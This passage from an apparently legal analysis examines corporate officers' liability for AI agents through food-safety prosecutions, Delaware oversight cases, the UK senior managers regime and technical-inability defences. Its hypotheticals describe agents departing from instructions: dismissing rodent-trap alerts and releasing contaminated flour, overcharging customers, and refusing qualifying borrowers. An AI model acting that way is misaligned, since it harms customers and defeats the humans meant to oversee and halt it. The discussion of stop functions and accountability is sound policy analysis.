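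Park's lawyers never asked the judge to instruct the jury on this point, and the Court did not decide whether his evidence would have been enough, though a footnote suggests that he would have struggled. The Court observed that even if no president could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, one might still be able to prevent or promptly remedy basic hygiene failures in 16 warehouses. Even if the size of a business excuses an officer from knowing every detail, it won't excuse an obvious problem in a manageable number of places.

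Lower courts soon had to decide how much foresight the law required of officers. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Y. Hata & Company* (1976), birds flew in and out of a food warehouse on Maui, perched on sacks of rice and ate from them. The company and its president, Minoru Hata, had known about the birds since August 1971 and had tried several devices to keep them out. When FDA inspectors came in May and June 1972, the company was planning to enclose the food in a huge wire cage. Hata argued that he had been powerless to build the cage because the materials had not yet arrived from the mainland.

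The trial judge refused to put the impossibility defence to the jury, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. Hata had not seriously considered a cage until the spring of 1972. A wire cage is "scarcely a novel preventive device", the judges wrote, and someone with far less than the highest foresight would have thought of one the previous August. He may well have been unable to build it in May, but his own earlier choices had caused that, and the court considered what he could have done from the day he learned of the problem.

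The Ninth Circuit also decided *United States v. Starr* (1976) on the same day. Dean Starr was secretary-treasurer of a food company and in charge of hygiene at its warehouse. Mice moved in after a farmer ploughed the field next door. An FDA inspector found numerous violations, and a colleague of Starr's ordered the janitor to fix them in the inspector's presence. When the inspector returned a month later, the janitor had not fixed them. Starr blamed the ploughing, which he called a natural event, and the janitor, whom he accused of sabotage.

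The court rejected both excuses and upheld Starr's fines of $200 on each of three counts. The judges said anyone with a minimum of foresight would expect mice to flee a freshly ploughed field. Starr had also never checked on the janitor's progress, and an officer's duty includes anticipating and counteracting negligent or deliberate failures by the people to whom he delegates.

Both decisions left it unclear what an officer would have to prove for the defence to succeed. In *United States v. New England Grocers Supply Co* (1980), a federal district court in Massachusetts set out two readings. Under the first, the defence concerns only the officer's position in the company, and evidence of powerlessness rebuts the prosecution's evidence that the officer had authority. Under the second, officers with full authority can still avoid conviction by showing that they took "extraordinary care" but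 failed to prevent the violation. Chief Judge Caffrey adopted the more lenient reading, partly because a second conviction carries severe penalties. He added that an officer may always argue lack of authority as well.

Caffrey reversed all three officers' convictions and sent their cases back for new findings. A magistrate had convicted the company's president, Julian Leavitt, merely for being president, and it was unclear whether the magistrate had required proof beyond reasonable doubt for the other two. Caffrey admitted that *Park* had left a fine line between convicting officers for their position and convicting them for their responsibility, "arguably no wider than a corporate bylaw". Acme's bylaws gave its chief executive "general and active supervision" of the business, and a witness read that passage out at Park's trial. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the prosecution can begin with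 evidence of formal authority, and an officer who never had real authority must then produce evidence that it was missing.

In *United States v. Gel Spice Co., Inc.* (1984), a federal district court in New York applied both readings to two brothers. FDA inspectors visited the family's spice warehouse in Brooklyn four times between 1976 and 1979 and found rodents or their droppings each time. Barry Engel, the president, ran the plant and its hygiene. Andre Engel, the vice-president, ran sales and stood in for his brother during three of the inspections. The court acquitted Andre because the prosecution had not proved that he had authority over hygiene.

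In *United States v. Gel Spice Company, Inc*, Barry Engel claimed that the infestation had been impossible to prevent. He had used four outside exterminators in five years, and they came every week or two. The court was not persuaded, because inspectors had found empty bait boxes, and a hole in a sliding door that they noted in March 1977 was still open in July. The company had also passed an inspection some years earlier, so the building evidently could be kept clean. When the defendants complained that the government had never said what else they should have done, the court replied that they had to produce evidence of extraordinary care. It also held that the company could not use the impossibility defence. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions in 1985. Engel received two years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

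In none of these opinions did the court find that an officer had taken extraordinary care and still failed. Andre Engel, the only officer who went free, did so because hygiene was never his job. Every other officer is held to a severe standard. They must think of ordinary precautions as soon as they learn of a problem, check that subordinates have carried out their orders, and keep changing a method that isn't working. An officer who does all this could succeed with the defence, but a court will look at the whole period in which the officer could have acted.

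### A food warehouse run by AI agents

As of December 2026, no reported case appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI agent's conduct. The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November, but it targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026). In *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects courts and regulators generally to look to the humans and companies behind an agent, and cites a recent California law that bars defendants from asserting that AI caused the harm. Such a rule would not obviously affect the powerlessness defence, because that defence concerns the officer's own power.

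Suppose a food distributor uses AI agents to run hygiene in its 12 warehouses. The agents read the sensors on the rodent traps, book pest-control visits, order cleaning and release stock for sale. The company rents the underlying model from a developer, and the distributor's head of operations is responsible for hygiene. At one warehouse, the agents start treating the trap alerts as sensor faults and cancel the pest-control visits. Five weeks later, an FDA inspector finds mouse droppings on sacks of flour that the agents have cleared for sale.

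The prosecution would have little trouble proving the basic case, because the company held food in filthy conditions and the officer had authority over hygiene but did not prevent the violation. It would not matter that no human knew, or that the agents had departed from their instructions, as Starr's janitor had. If the agents had made a similar mistake at another warehouse the year before, the prosecution could use it as it used the Philadelphia letter against Park. That evidence might be even stronger than the letter, since the same model would have been running in both warehouses.

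The officer could argue that there was no way to stop the agents. Suppose, though, that the developer had offered a stop function, which halts the release of stock at a chosen warehouse until a human has checked it, and the officer never asked the company to buy it. The stop function closely resembles the cage in Hata. It is hardly novel, and an officer with the foresight the Ninth Circuit expected would have demanded one before handing over the warehouses. A court would probably treat the lack of one as the officer's own omission.

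Suppose the officer did ask, twice and in writing, and the board refused because of the cost. The board also refused to let the officer close a warehouse, hold back stock or hire human inspectors. This officer has a good defence on either reading from *New England Grocers*. The board had kept the authority for itself, so the officer was in the same position as Andre Engel despite having a different job title, and the written requests are evidence of care. A prosecutor might reply that the officer should have reported the board to the FDA or resigned, but none of these opinions requires either step, and resigning would not have stopped the mouse infestation.

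In practice, a board is more likely to refuse the stop function but leave the officer's other powers intact. If the officer could still close the warehouse, the defence that he was powerless is much weaker. In *Y. Hata* the government argued that an officer is powerless only if he could not even suspend the business, and the court left the point open. If later courts accept that argument, an officer who can only shut down the whole operation would have to do so, regardless of lost sales.

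The padlock also shows that liability under the doctrine does not depend on override authority. A jury would have to decide whether the officer could have kept contaminated food away from customers, and the officer might have done that with traps, a torch and a weekly walk round the building, without interfering with the agents. An officer can therefore be guilty despite having no means of overriding the agents, and can comply with the Act without acquiring any.

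Speed is harder to fit into the case law. Hata had nine months to think of installing a cage, and Starr had a month to check on his janitor. Agents could release a contaminated lot minutes after it arrived, too fast for any officer to correct the violation "promptly". A court could still convict under the duty to prevent violations, since the officer could have required a day's delay before any stock left the building. An officer who argued that there were too many decisions to check would probably get the same answer Park got about his shops, even though a person can check 12 buildings for mice but not ten thousand decisions a night.

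The doctrine doesn't give the officer any power in any of these variations. A court looks at the authority the company had already given the officer and punishes a failure to use it or to ask for more. The Act doesn't entitle an officer to a stop function or require a board to grant one. When the court acquits the officer whose board refused, the agents keep running the warehouses as before. Convicting the officer who never asked doesn't install a stop function either, although that officer's successor will probably request one.

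The fifth premise of the argument for officer duties, that courts will not excuse an officer who lacks the power to intervene, is therefore only partly true of this doctrine. Courts refuse to excuse officers who neglected to obtain that power, but they should excuse officers whose company denied it to them. A written refusal from the board may protect an officer who fears prosecution almost as well as the stop function would, and it is easier to get. The directors who signed the refusal are in a worse position, because they had the authority the officer lacked and *Park* allows prosecutors to charge more than one person for the same violation. The threat to directors could make boards more willing to pay for controls, but how often it does is an empirical question.

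## Officers' duties to supervise and to take reasonable steps

In food, drugs and a few other fields, US officers can commit a crime without knowing of it. Otherwise, officers are usually liable only if they fall short of some standard of conduct. Two such rules deal with supervision. In Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue officers who fail to oversee their part of the business. In the UK, regulators can fine senior managers of banks and other financial firms who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Both rules could cover an officer in charge of AI agents, but they differ in whether the officer can comply just by watching the agents or must also be able to stop them.

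### Delaware's oversight duty

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which concerns how attentively they make decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. It was long unclear what they owed when something went wrong that they had never discussed. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, addressed this in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system to inform them whether the company is obeying the law. He also said that a claim for breach of this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win, because only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show bad faith.

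The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a banking group, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, and the system's failure to catch the transactions did not make the directors disloyal.

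Some boards fall below even this standard. Three people died in 2015 in a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, and shareholders sued in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. The company replied that it followed FDA rules and that managers briefed the directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board had made no effort to monitor it. By the same reasoning, the board of a firm that runs on AI agents needs regular reports on whether the agents obey the law.

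### The extension to officers

These three cases concerned directors. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, its former global head of human resources, for allowing a culture of sexual harassment to develop. Employees had filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and walked out in 30 cities, then filed more complaints and went on strike in ten cities. The shareholders alleged that Fairhurst's department ignored reports of harassment and that he had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that officers owe no duty of oversight.

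Laster disagreed. Directors depend on officers for their information, so officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that produce it. They must also watch for red flags, meaning information a senior officer or the board would want, and either deal with them or report them upward. Officers mostly answer for their own areas, but an officer who receives credible evidence of lawbreaking elsewhere can't dismiss it as "not in my area". McDermott Will & Schulte's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes that the duty therefore depends more on context for officers than for directors. A chief executive's area is the whole company, while a head of operations answers mainly for operations.

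An officer breaches the duty only in bad faith, by consciously making no effort to set up an information system or by consciously ignoring red flags. Gross negligence is not enough, even though Delaware company law defines it as close to recklessness and makes it harder to prove than criminal negligence. John Park, the convicted food-chain president, would probably not have breached this duty, because he had asked about the rodents.

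Many of the remaining claims fail on procedural grounds. The right to sue an officer belongs to the company, so shareholders must first ask the board to bring the case, or set out specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially. In January 2023 the claim against Fairhurst had survived a lenient test that assumes the alleged facts are true. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the whole suit on 1 March. The claims against the directors failed because they had responded to the warnings, for example by hiring consultants and introducing new training. They could therefore decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, and Duane Morris (2023) explained that the claim against him was dismissed for this reason.

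### Monitoring AI agents under the oversight duty

If the retail chain were a Delaware company, its head of operations would have to make a real effort to find out whether the agents break the law. A weekly report of checkout prices that exceed advertised prices might be enough, if someone other than the agents checks a sample. If the report showed that the agents were overcharging customers, the officer would have to correct this or tell the board.

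The duty does not require the officer to be able to halt the agents. An officer with no power to intervene would satisfy it by monitoring the agents, documenting that monitoring, and passing on any warnings. An officer who files the monitoring reports and does nothing can be held liable, because the reports show what the officer knew.

The duty probably would not cover other failures. An officer who carelessly never thinks to ask for a stop function has not acted in bad faith. If the agents order too many candles, the chain loses money but breaks no law, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to foresee ordinary business losses.

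Reporting upward could still produce some control indirectly. Once the officer warns the board in writing, the directors risk a claim if they consciously ignore the warning, and they can pay for a stop function. But the McDonald's directors needed only to respond in good faith. A board that commissioned a consultant's review of the overcharging while leaving the agents running might well avoid liability.

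Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite’s Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025), by two partners at White & Case, lists AI governance among the new areas in which executives face personal exposure. The partners warn that executives can't delegate accountability to algorithms, and recommend clear roles, escalation procedures, a review of liability insurance and careful records of training and oversight. These steps would help an officer show good faith, but an officer could take all of them and still be unable to stop a payment.

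### Authority that a board may not give away

A separate Delaware rule limits how much power directors may hand over. State law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Directors can delegate widely, but they may not give up the duties central to managing the company or sign a contract that largely removes their duty to use their own judgement.

The Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications had given its chief executive, James Donald, an employment contract that made him responsible for the general management of the company. If he decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could leave with a large payment. A shareholder argued that the prospect of this payment would deter directors from overruling him. The court rejected the claim, holding that the board had kept its authority and that agreeing to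 a possible payment for using it was an ordinary business decision.

Delaware courts developed this rule in disputes about contracts between humans, so applying it to AI agents requires inference. Letting agents reorder stock would clearly be lawful, since boards routinely delegate that sort of work. A five-year contract with a developer that carries a heavy exit fee resembles Donald's contract and would probably be lawful too. The board would violate the rule if agents set the budget and chose the senior staff under a contract that barred the directors from changing the agents' instructions or switching them off until it expired.

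The outcome is less clear if no contract restricts the board but the chain has dismissed everyone who knew how to run the shops, so that halting the agents would close every branch. The directors would still have the right to halt them, and in *Grimes* a right that was expensive to use was enough. A court might decide differently if the cost were so ruinous that no board could accept it. Otherwise, the rule protects the board's formal authority but does little for its real authority. It also doesn't directly help the head of operations, because striking down the contract with the developer would return the right to the directors, who could decide not to use it.

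### The UK's senior managers regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most other regulated financial firms. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to trace failures at large banks to particular executives. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

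A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before taking up the post. The firm must give the regulator a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that manager answers for. The statement makes it much harder for the manager to claim that a problem was somebody else's responsibility.

Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can punish a senior manager if it proves that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
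2. the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they took reasonable steps. In 2016, before that rule took effect, it put the burden of proof on the regulators instead.

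Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, which apply the same test of reasonable steps more widely. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business obeys regulation and is "controlled effectively". If they delegate, they must choose an appropriate person and oversee that person's work. An AI agent is not a person, so a manager who leaves decisions to one has probably not delegated them in this sense and remains directly answerable for how the agent makes them.

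### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to rent its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and operate. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had previously run the Spanish part of SABIS. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out his responsibilities and where he fell short.

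Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its operations unstable. He also had real authority in practice, and was instrumental in TSB's decision to postpone the switch it had first planned for November 2017.

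TSB finally switched platforms over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. It moved the data successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. Some problems lasted for months. Returning to the Lloyds platform after the switch was "essentially impossible", so if Abarca had any power to prevent the failure, he had to use it beforehand.

The PRA faulted Abarca for not checking whether SABIS was ready. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them. On 5 April, SABIS sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence in the platform and referring to confirmations from the subcontractors it considered critical. The PRA found that these confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, and that the subcontractors had added caveats. Abarca did not verify whether SABIS had examined the confirmations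 critically. He then attested, in a single paragraph and without explanation, that TSB could rely on the letter. The board never received the letter itself.

There had also been warnings. TSB had moved a few services early, including mobile banking and cash machines, and each had run into problems. In October 2017 Abarca had contributed to a report that described some of the faults, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest of the migration.

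The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his post. It set a fine of £116,600 and cut it by 30%, to £81,620, because he settled early. TSB had paid the two regulators £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, or about 600 times Abarca's fine. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what the duty to take reasonable steps required.

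The memorandum recommending TSB's switch ran to 972 pages, and outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports. This documentation did not protect Abarca, because the PRA looked at whether he had good grounds for believing it. The case is good evidence that records alone are not enough. It is weaker evidence that a manager must have the power to intervene, because the PRA did not fine Abarca for lacking a way to reverse the migration.

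A manager whose firm rents an AI model is in a similar position to Abarca. The developer may offer a letter saying that its agents are safe, and may depend on a cloud provider and other suppliers that the firm has never dealt with. Under the PRA's approach, the manager can't simply pass that letter on. Someone at the firm has to test the claims, and test them again when the agents make mistakes or the developer updates the model. If the agents can do something irreversible, the checks have to happen beforehand.

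### What the regulators have said about AI

Neither the FCA nor the PRA has written separate rules for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, both hold that existing rules apply, including the senior managers regime, the outsourcing rules and the PRA's guidance on model risk. That guidance expects the banks it covers to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* reports that the FCA consulted on whether to require firms to make one senior manager specifically responsible for AI. Addleshaw Goddard also discuss how a senior manager's existing duty applies when their firm leaves decisions to AI.

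The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the regulators, concluded in its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI. One recommendation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, was that the FCA should explain by the end of 2026 how far senior managers are accountable for harm caused through AI, and what level of assurance they need. The law firm HCR Law hoped the guidance would settle whether a manager may rely on a general understanding of an AI tool or must also understand its more complex features.

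The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), lists governance and accountability among its three main subjects and advises firms to be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained on 18 November that the findings did little to clarify those expectations.

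Six days later the FCA addressed AI agents directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if another company supplies the system. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their agents have, what risks the agents create, and what controls they need to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations".

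Real-time control is close to what an officer needs to override an agent. But the expectation applies to the firm as a whole, and the firm could meet much of it with automatic limits, such as a cap on payments. It does not necessarily require the named senior manager to be able to step in personally.

### Monitoring AI agents under the UK regime

A lender might use AI agents to decide which struggling borrowers may make lower repayments. Before launch, the senior manager responsible would need to have staff test the agents on past cases, check the developer's claims about them, and find out how the lender can pause them. After launch, the manager would need to have someone review a sample of decisions, and would have to act on the results.

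If the agents start refusing borrowers who qualify, and the manager watches the refusals rise on a dashboard for a month, good records will not help the manager much, because the duty includes taking reasonable steps to stop a breach from continuing. A manager with no means of stopping it would have to explain why the lender launched the agents without a pause function and why nobody sent the refusals to human staff. Documented monitoring without power to intervene would therefore usually fail the UK test, though it would usually pass Delaware's.

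The exception, as with the powerlessness defence, is a manager who asked the board for the power, and for every cheaper safeguard, and was refused them all. A regulator would struggle to show that a reasonable person in that position could have done more. It could still pursue the lender, and perhaps the executives who refused, if they are senior managers too.

| | Delaware oversight duty | UK senior managers regime |
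|---|---|---|
| Fault | Bad faith | Failure to take reasonable steps |
| Burden of proof | On the shareholders or company bringing the claim | On the regulator |
| Sanction | Damages, paid to the company | Fine, public censure, restriction or loss of approval, or a ban |
| Who enforces | The board, or shareholders who get past the demand rule | The FCA and the PRA |
| Monitoring without power to intervene | Usually enough if the officer reports red flags | Usually not enough, unless the officer tried to obtain the power and could not |

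Both models initially give the officer the benefit of the doubt, but a UK regulator has the easier case to make. It must show that a manager did too little, while a Delaware plaintiff must show that an officer knew and chose to do nothing. The regulator can also demand documents from the firm as it investigates, whereas Delaware shareholders often must set out detailed facts before seeing most of the company's records.

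The UK regulators also supervise the firm itself, so they can act before a breach occurs. If the FCA learned that the lender could not pause its agents, it could require the lender to stop using them until it was able to pause them. This would do more to give the senior manager real authority than a larger fine would, and it would rest on the regulator's power over the firm, not on the manager's personal duty.

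## When courts accept that compliance is technically impossible

If a regulator ordered a lender to pause its AI agents, the lender might reply that nobody there knew how. This would be a claim of technical inability, meaning that a system cannot do what the law or a court order requires. Long before AI agents ran businesses, companies and developers made such claims about file sharing, internet calls, encrypted messages and software that nobody can change once it is running.

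A general rule that excuses technical inability lets firms gain by building systems they cannot control, but one that doesn't excuse it punishes people for failing to do something they could not have done.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stop function for the retail chain's agents costs £200,000. The chain sees a 10% chance that a court will one day order it to halt the agents, and the penalty for disobeying is £5 million. If courts don't accept inability as an excuse, a chain without a stop function expects to lose 10% of £5 million, or £500,000, so it should buy one. If courts do accept it, the chain can save the £200,000 without risking the penalty. It also gains an advantage over a rival that bought the function, because the rival has to obey the order and lose business.

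The strict rule works less well if no developer sells a stop function at any price. The threat of a penalty can then only deter the chain from using agents at all. That may be the right result for dangerous agents, but it means losing the benefits of useful and mostly harmless ones. The strict rule can also penalize the wrong person, such as a head of operations who joined after the chain had installed the agents.

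Courts can avoid much of the dilemma by looking at how the inability arose. A chain that cannot halt its agents today might have been able to if it had chosen a different design last year, which would make its inability self-made. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it rejected the powerlessness defence of a warehouse president who had thought of a bird cage nine months too late. But the earlier choice may have had a good reason, such as protecting customers' privacy. Finding that the inability was self-made also doesn't help a judge who wants the agents halted immediately.

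### Inability as a defence to contempt

Disobeying a court order is contempt of court. In civil contempt, a US court jails or fines people to make them obey, and stops once they do. In criminal contempt, it punishes them for having disobeyed.

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Rylander* (1983) concerned a company president who said he did not have his companies' records. In January 1979 the US tax authority summoned Rylander to produce the books of two corporations. He avoided court papers for months, and a year later a judge ordered him to hand over the books, but he turned up without them. At a hearing in October 1980, he swore that he did not have the records and had not passed them to anyone else. He then refused to answer the government's questions, saying the answers might incriminate him. The judge held him in contempt, an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court sided with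 the judge 8–1.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, accepted that present inability is a defence. A court "will not be blind to evidence that compliance is now factually impossible", because neither the court nor the party seeking contempt would then have any reason to continue the proceeding. But anyone who claims inability must produce evidence. Rylander's oath did not count, since he had not let the government test it. He also could not argue at the contempt hearing that he had lacked the records when the judge first ordered him to produce them, because he should have raised that before the judge made the order.

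A firm that cannot halt its agents would have to tell the judge so before the judge issued the order, and it would need engineers who could explain why under cross-examination.

Justice Marshall's dissent described the older rule on self-made inability. A court could not hold people in civil contempt for failing to do what they were currently unable to do, even if they had wrongfully failed to do it when they could. The rule follows from the purpose of civil contempt, which is to compel compliance. If an executive destroyed the only stop function, jailing the executive until the agents halted could last for life and would not stop them. Criminal contempt is better suited to punishing the destruction. The Department of Justice's archived manual page, *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, describes good-faith inability as a complete defence to criminal contempt, but an executive who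 destroyed the controls could hardly claim good faith.

The Ninth Circuit was less sure that people who arrange their own inability to comply should escape civil contempt. Denyse and Michael Anderson had sold investments in television advertising that were part of a Ponzi scheme, and their company kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions. Their profits were in a trust in the Cook Islands. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued them in 1998, a judge ordered them to return the money to the United States. They faxed the request to the foreign company that was their co-trustee, and the company refused. Under the trust's terms, the court order was an "event of duress" that automatically removed the Andersons as trustees.

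In *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), the Andersons argued that inability to comply is a complete defence to civil contempt, even for people who cause it themselves. Judge Wiggins was "not certain" that it would be a defence here, because the whole purpose of their trust was to frustrate US courts, but he did not decide the question. The case therefore doesn't rule out this defence, although it does make it much harder to prove. The Andersons had to show "categorically and in detail" why they could not comply, and Wiggins held that the burden is especially high for people with trusts like theirs, because their attempts to obey are likely to be a charade.

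The couple failed because they still controlled the trust. They were its "protectors", which allowed them to certify that no event of duress had occurred. They had also withdrawn more than $1 million from it to pay their taxes. When the FTC told the judge that they were protectors, they immediately tried to resign, which Wiggins took as a sign that they knew the office gave them control. The trial judge had jailed them in June 1998 and released them that December, although they were still in contempt.

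A firm could try something similar by signing a contract that gives the developer control of the agents as soon as a court intervenes. A judge who followed Wiggins would look for any power the firm had kept, such as the right to cancel the agents' passwords or stop paying for their servers, and most firms will have kept at least one. Pressure on individuals also has limits, since the Andersons spent six months in custody without using their power to comply.

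### Filters, wiretaps and encryption

The Andersons could comply fully or not at all, but technology companies more often claim that they can comply only in part. Napster let people copy music from one another's computers and kept a central index of the available files. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2002), the Ninth Circuit reviewed an order that required Napster to block copyrighted songs. The record companies had to identify each song and at least one file that contained it. Napster then had to search its index continually and block every file containing that song.

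Napster's first filter relied on file names, so users could evade it by misspelling the names. After three months of monitoring, the trial judge was still dissatisfied. Napster switched off file transfers to install a better filter that recognised songs by their sound. The judge then ordered Napster to keep transfers off until the new filter worked well enough, and told it that "the standard is, to get it down to zero".

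Napster objected that an earlier ruling in the same dispute had limited its duty to what its system's "current architecture" allowed. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because Napster could already search its index and expel users, and the new filter was just a better way of using those powers. The company had to do "everything feasible" to block the songs it had been told about. This wording leaves some room for inability, but the trial judge had found that Napster could still make the filter more effective and could stay closed in the meantime.

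In a brief for an earlier appeal, posted online by the digital rights group EFF, Napster's lawyers had written that the company could not comply with the original order and "continue to operate its peer-to-peer system". Many companies that claim technical inability likewise mean that they cannot comply and stay in business, which is a claim about cost. Unlike jail in the Andersons' case, the Napster order also gave the company a direct reason to make compliance possible, because the judge would let the service return only with a working filter.

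Skype, the internet calling company, made a stronger claim in Belgium after an investigating judge ordered it in 2012 to help intercept a suspect's calls. Skype handed over some data but said it had no technical means of providing the calls themselves. A Belgian court fined it €30,000 in 2016, and an appeals court in Antwerp upheld the fine the following year. The courts held that a company offering calls in Belgium must organise itself so that it can obey Belgian wiretap orders. They did not accept Skype's inability to comply as an excuse, because it resulted from how Skype had set up its service.

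In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the government, although the reasoning above implies that a messaging company that encrypts its users' messages should also lose. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to provide the means of decrypting the messages of several users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that this was impossible for its "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company would have had to weaken the encryption for everybody.

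The court accepted this account of the technology. It held that a duty to decrypt such messages interfered disproportionately with the right to private life, because it would expose millions of people who were under no suspicion. The court was deciding whether Russia had violated the rights of the applicant, a Telegram user named Anton Podchasov, and it did not decide whether Telegram had an excuse for disobeying.

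Like Skype, Telegram was unable to comply because of its own design choice, in this case its form of encryption. The outcomes differed because the Belgian courts considered what a company owed the state, while the European court considered what the state owed a user. A design choice that makes a company unable to comply is easier to defend if it protects people outside the company. It is hard to think of a comparable right that depends on a shop's inability to halt its purchasing agents. But some limits on override do protect others. For example, a bank might make it impossible for any single manager to switch off its fraud-checking agents.

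### Three rulings on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. A user might pay 100 Ether, a cryptocurrency, into a pool, receive a password, and later use it to withdraw 100 Ether to a different address. If thousands of people use the same pool, an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

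Tornado Cash has lawful uses. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) mentions a man who used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. North Korean hackers also used it to launder stolen money.

The developers, who included Alexey Pertsev and Roman Storm, could at first change the contracts that ran the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts became immutable, meaning nobody can alter, remove or control them. Courts in two countries have since had to decide the legal consequences.

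A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The Dutch judiciary's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024), reports his argument that preventing abuse was up to the users and that Tornado Cash's technical design made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court replied that the tool worked the way he and his co-founders had built it, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so.

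The court bluntly refused to excuse an inability that Pertsev had created himself, but the conviction rested on more than the missing control. Pertsev had taken part in chat groups that discussed hacks and the stolen Ether flowing into Tornado Cash. When victims contacted him, he told them he could do nothing. He also kept developing the tool until his arrest in August 2022, and each new step made its users harder to trace. The court held that he had accepted the risk of obvious criminal use. Someone who released similar software without knowing of any abuse, and then stopped working on it, would have a stronger defense.

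Pertsev has appealed. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether a developer should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with code that nobody can change, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026). The fund campaigns for developers like Pertsev, but the objection is serious. People still use the contracts, so a developer who walked away in 2020 could in principle become guilty of new crimes every year without doing anything. The objection helps Pertsev less, because he did not walk away. The appeals court had set no hearing date by mid-2026, and a moderator at the event where de Boer spoke hoped for a hearing in 2027.

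Six months after Pertsev's conviction, a US court drew the opposite conclusion from the same inability to control Tornado Cash. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, prohibiting any dealings with 37 of its smart contracts, and six users sued. The sanctions law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in an opinion by Willett that the immutable contracts are nobody's property because nobody can own or control them. *What is “property”?* (2024), on the legal blog 600 Camp, notes that the contracts also fell outside the Treasury's own, more detailed definition of property. The Treasury lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*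 (2026).

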